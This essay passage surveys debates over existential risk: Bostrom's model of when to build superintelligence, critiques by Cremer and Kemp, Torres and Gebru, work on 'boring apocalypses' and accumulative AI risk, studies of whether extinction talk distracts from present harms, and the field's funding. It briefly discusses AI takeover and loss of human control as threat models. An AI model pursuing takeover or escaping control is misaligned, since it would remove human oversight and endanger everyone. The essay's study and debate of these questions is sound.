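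One reader calculated what would happen if people cared even slightly about later generations. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best purely selfish plan is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%. Because life expectancy changes so little over the first decade, a small sacrifice for later generations would greatly reduce the risk.

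Consent is another problem. Surgeons need their patients' permission, but building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström wants the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He calls Bostrom's silence on the subject "shockingly elitist". Bostrom told another critic that one can analyse a patient's options without making the patient's decision, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal. Even so, a majority that understood his calculation might reject it, and nothing in the paper would show that they were wrong.

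Another reader recast the 97% limit as a bargain in which the authorities kill 97% of people for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in Bostrom's version, but most people would find this bargain monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop. The example still shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide on its own. For future generations, Bostrom's version is the worse of the two, because a failed launch would leave nobody alive to have descendants.

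Other critics questioned the range of outcomes in the model. It assigns a positive value to every year of life after a successful launch, so it cannot represent a world in which a few people use superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom also accepts that effective treatments for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify a delay of as much as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely they are. If Tegmark is right that controllable AI tools could produce such treatments, there would be much less reason to hurry.

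### A tension that goes back to 2002

The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his warnings, but both sides of the disagreement already appeared in his 2002 article. He wrote there that "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks". He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that once they had it, it could advise them on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnology weapons existed without a defence. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

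In a note to the same article, Bostrom wrote that if a good future ought to include many of the people now alive, the 150,000 deaths then occurring each day were part of a disaster that was already under way and might itself be existential. That would be a reason to hurry, but the main text put survival ahead of speed. Under maxipok, almost any delay is worth accepting if it makes survival more likely.

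A small change to the model shows how far apart these positions are. Suppose that only humanity's survival counts, and that dangers other than AI carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year until a successful launch ends them. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9%

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is about 38 years, compared with nine when only the lives of existing people count. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in the extra 29 years. Safety research would probably slow down long before then, which would make a long wait less attractive. Still, someone who accepts Bostrom's earlier arguments about the value of the future seems to have good reason to wait much longer than his 2026 paper recommends.

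### Rees, and the calls of 2026

Rees belongs to neither camp, although he and Bostrom both sat on the Future of Life Institute's early scientific advisory board. He accepts that electronic minds may succeed us, but he has never shown much interest in hurrying their development so that people can live longer. Rees, who is 84, has written that he would rather end his days in an English churchyard than in a Californian refrigerator. He fears the failure of fragile systems more than an AI takeover. He therefore has more reason to want strict international rules for existing AI than to wait until AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

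Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had described the dangers of AI at length in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* while insisting that companies must keep developing it. In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same.

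Amodei's proposal is closer to Bostrom's position than to Tegmark's because it would slow the work without forbidding it. But Amodei wants companies to control their speed now, while Bostrom would save most of the caution for the final stage.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to NDTV Profit, the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord might help expose a dangerous system before its release, but it meets neither of the conditions in the institute's statement. Each company can also keep building superintelligence while it waits for the others to stop.

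## Does the field frame danger in a biased or harmful way?

Bostrom and Tegmark disagree about when anyone should build superintelligence, but both treat this as a question about the future of humanity as a whole. Some critics say that framing danger this way assumes a contested ideal of progress, downplays real suffering, overlooks slow decline, and spreads alarm that is itself harmful.

### Whose idea of a good future?

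Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the field from the inside. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Rees co-founded. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. It combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that there is value in using technology to become something more than human.
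- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total, whoever enjoys it.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

Probably few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey measured public opinion, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many people would agree with transhumanism if asked.

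Their clearest example is permanent stagnation, since Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone. An essay published by CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, argues that if losing humanity's technological potential is an existential catastrophe, a movement that opposes pursuing that potential could itself count as an existential risk.

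Ord tried to avoid this problem by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He suggests people should first make themselves safe and then take a long time to decide together what future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a loss, for instance, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not. Cremer and Kemp grant that an asteroid strike would remove almost every option anyone values, but the difficulty arises when one good future rules out another.

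Cremer and Kemp also suspect that the approach affects policy. Ord considers AI the greatest danger, yet his book recommends research on making advanced AI safe and does not propose delaying or stopping its development. That complaint was fair in 2021, but it no longer applies to everyone they had in mind. They list Tegmark's *Life 3.0* among the books that share the techno-utopian outlook, and Tegmark's institute now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

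Cremer and Kemp propose to separate questions that the term "existential risk" combines. Scientists can study how likely a global catastrophe is and how likely it is to end in extinction. How bad extinction would be and what kind of society is worth having are ethical questions. Separating these questions would at least stop journalists from reporting Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

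But a purely factual definition would leave out permanent tyranny, which people with very different values want to prevent. Cremer and Kemp partly allow for this when they suggest identifying the dystopias that most moral theories reject. They also accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct. I think their objection succeeds against Bostrom's treatment of stagnation, which makes a dispute about values look like a matter of definition. It only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction, which people can support for many other reasons.

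### "Mere ripples"

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that past disasters such as the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were tragic for the people affected, but that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he printed a graph of world population and pointed out that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely show up on it.

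Bostrom's grid classes genocide as a local risk, with the destruction of several Native American peoples as an example. Schuster and Woods (2021) call this callous in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*. They argue that genocide concerns the whole species because its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. That would permanently reduce humanity's potential, which is part of Bostrom's own definition of existential risk. They also quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

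Schuster and Woods also tested Bostrom's complaint that hardly anyone studies human extinction. In March 2020 they repeated his search of the Scopus database and found 100 papers on human extinction and 2,103 on dung beetles, but also 7,166 on genocide. On JSTOR, a database used mainly in the humanities and social sciences, a search for "human extinction" gave 66,809 results, more than a search for "genocide". Many of those articles may simply contain the words "human" and "extinction". The Scopus count is better evidence that Bostrom had overlooked a large body of relevant research on how people come to destroy one another.

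The world's population did recover, and a defender could say that Bostrom was stating that fact. But a people that has been wiped out does not return when the world's population recovers, so the graph measures only part of the loss. Bostrom also used the concept to set priorities as well as to sort disasters, and in 2013 he warned against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". By his first calculation, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more lives than were lost in the Second World War.

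The philosopher Émile Torres thinks such sums are dangerous. Torres once wrote a book supporting longtermism, but in *Against longtermism* calls the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". An earlier essay in the magazine Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn that climate change will not be an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. In that essay, Torres argued that longtermists trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss similar ones in the future.

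Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases to test their principles, and Torres has found little evidence that longtermists act on such cases. Most longtermists treat the idea of killing people for a tiny reduction in extinction risk as a paradox to solve. Brennan also thinks concern for the future can make present dangers seem more serious. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about one in 1,000. To a longtermist, that risk might justify a temporary ban on air travel if AI and engineered pathogens did not seem more dangerous.

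Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute is about facts, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone in the next 30 years. This explains why longtermists rank AI above climate change, but not why someone would rank a small reduction in either danger above a programme that is certain to save millions of people from malaria. That ranking depends on how much future lives count.

Brennan concedes that a movement is somewhat dangerous when its members, unlike most philosophers, act on their conclusions. Many of them refuse to follow an argument once it seems to require something terrible, but they struggle to name the principle that justifies stopping. This is a weakness in the theory, but Torres has not shown that it has led to atrocities.

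### Ideas, ancestry and motives

Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope new kinds of minds will spread through space, while singularitarians expect machines to surpass people fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible.

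Gebru and Torres make several kinds of claim in the paper that sets out the idea, and each needs its own evidence. One claim, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as artificial general intelligence for safety. This engineering argument is serious and doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Companies do test their models for particular dangers, but passing those tests doesn't show that a system is safe in every situation.

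*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also claims that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Bostrom's 2002 paper offers some support for this, because it lists "dysgenic pressures" among the possible existential risks. This is the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people will have more children, although Bostrom thought evolution would work too slowly for it to matter. But even a shameful origin would not show whether an AI system could escape human control.

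Gebru and Torres also say that racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes are still widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Showing how widespread these attitudes are would take surveys or a systematic study of how AI companies behave, rather than quotations from prominent individuals. The accusation about avoiding accountability might be true of a company that talks about distant dangers while it lobbies against regulation, but it does not fit Tegmark, who wants governments to forbid work on AGI.

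Brennan sees some use in the acronym because it draws attention to assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape the whole future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when someone can fear AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other galaxies.

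### Boring apocalypses

Critics also say the field looks for a single event that could kill everyone and misses disasters that build up slowly. In 2018 the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas called these "boring apocalypses". They argued that researchers concentrate on hazards, such as a virus or a hostile machine, and pay too little attention to vulnerability (the weakness that lets a hazard do damage) and exposure (how much of humanity the hazard could reach).

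Cremer and Kemp similarly point out that researchers on climate change and natural disasters now study how one failure causes others, and how attempts to help can go wrong. Ord treats supervolcanoes as a potential existential danger, but a much smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure the world depends on. Cremer and Kemp think it is better to ask how much climate change adds to the total chance of extinction, and by what routes. They think it is a mistake to ask whether it is an existential risk.

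A simple example shows what a list of separate dangers can leave out. Suppose civilisation can survive the failure of its food trade, its power grids or its governments, but not the failure of all three in the same year. Each fails in one year out of ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in a given year is

0.1³ = 0.1%

Now suppose that one year in ten brings a crisis, such as a great war, in which each system has a 50% chance of failing. In other years the chance is about 5.6%, so each system still fails one year in ten on average. But the chance that all three fail together is

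0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.056³ ≈ 1.3%

or about 13 times as high. The figures are invented, but somebody who estimated the risk to each system separately would get the same answer in both cases.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls a sudden takeover by a superintelligence a decisive risk. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms from AI could make other existential risks worse. Its authors called it only a first step and hoped that others would estimate how likely each route is.

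Some AI researchers share the concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

The field's founders did consider slow failure. Bostrom's first list of existential risks included several slow disasters, his book on superintelligence allows for a gradual loss of control, and Rees has long feared the breakdown of connected systems. Rees also co-wrote a Cambridge classification that sorts global catastrophes by which vital systems would fail, how the harm would spread, and why people might fail to prevent it. The criticism that the field neglects slow failure is therefore fairer about where attention and money have gone than about what the concept of existential risk allows.

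Almost any social problem could contribute to a collapse, so the idea of accumulative risk cannot guide spending until somebody estimates how much each problem contributes. Its defenders must also explain why survivors would never rebuild, a gap Bostrom noticed in scenarios of permanent collapse. The account of extinction by gradual decline is missing at least as many steps as the account of extinction by AI, which Cremer and Kemp call incomplete.

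### False alarms and fatalism

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues against talk of doom in general. Predictions of catastrophe have a long record of failure, and he thinks false alarms can themselves be dangerous. American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out not to exist, encouraged the nuclear arms race. Fanciful dangers can also draw limited money and attention away from real ones. And if people believe that humanity is doomed whatever they do, they may stop trying to solve problems such as climate change.

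A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, so a failed prediction does not always show that the danger was exaggerated. Pinker mentions the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the code. It is hard to tell how much trouble they prevented, because places that did far less also had few problems.

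*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, gives a reason to tolerate some false alarms. Emergency departments investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. This is sensible when the response is research or a laboratory inspection. But an arms race does far more harm than an unnecessary test, so Pinker's warning is strongest where the proposed response is drastic.

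There is less evidence for fatalism. The Americans whom Coleman and his colleagues surveyed wanted the world to spend far more on preventing extinction, which does not suggest despair. Inaction may be a more common reaction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action on AI. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they are criticising the field's tactics more than its concerns.

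### Does extinction distract from present harms?

The worry about limited attention became a public dispute in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already causes harm, for instance through biased decisions and misinformation. It compared doomsday talk to a magician's sleight of hand and said such talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replied that governments have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that choices made now may limit what people can do later.

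*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction may not have caused the rush of investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment. More investment would not necessarily draw attention away from current harms. The paper does accept, though, that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could have that effect.

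Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five headlines with short introductions, either all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

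The headlines about extinction made people take that danger more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about extinction | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
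|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, out of 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, out of 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, out of 10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact, out of 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in rated impact in the second experiment supports the distraction argument. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

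This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. Participants could also give both dangers ten out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor with limited pages or a parliament with limited time has to choose between them.

Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not how funders, journalists or lawmakers behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that their finding counts against a simple account of how individuals respond, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. Researchers could test the effect on funding by checking whether agencies and foundations that began to fund work on extinction then spent less on present harms than similar bodies that did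 not.

### Who pays for the research?

The distraction argument is partly about money, and a few very rich donors have supplied much of the field's funding. Cremer and Kemp report that philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy, which made the largest grants to Bostrom's institute, got its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million.

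Rich donors can influence which questions people study, as grants for work on human enhancement did in the Oxford institute's early years, though their funding doesn't make an argument wrong. Cremer and Kemp also point out that some donors hold advisory posts, and that techno-utopian ideas resemble those popular in Silicon Valley, where several donors made their fortunes. If most of a field's money comes from people with a similar outlook, researchers who share it will find it easier to get jobs, even if no donor interferes.

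Criticizing the field may also become risky. In an online post that accompanied their paper, Cremer and Kemp described disagreements with colleagues over whether publishing it might cost them or their institutes funding. They published it anyway, while both worked at leading institutes in the field. The Cambridge centre included a version of the paper in a 2024 anthology of research on global risk, which opens with a history of the field that Torres co-wrote.

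The field has changed in other ways too. Beard and Cooke wrote *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (2023) with colleagues who included Kemp, academics from several universities and a member of the international Red Cross federation. MacAskill, though still a longtermist, now rejects maxipok. Researchers have begun to ask people in the United States and China for their views on extinction. But Cremer and Kemp wanted more than surveys and called for democratic deliberation about which risks are worth taking. The public still has little say over which research the donors fund.
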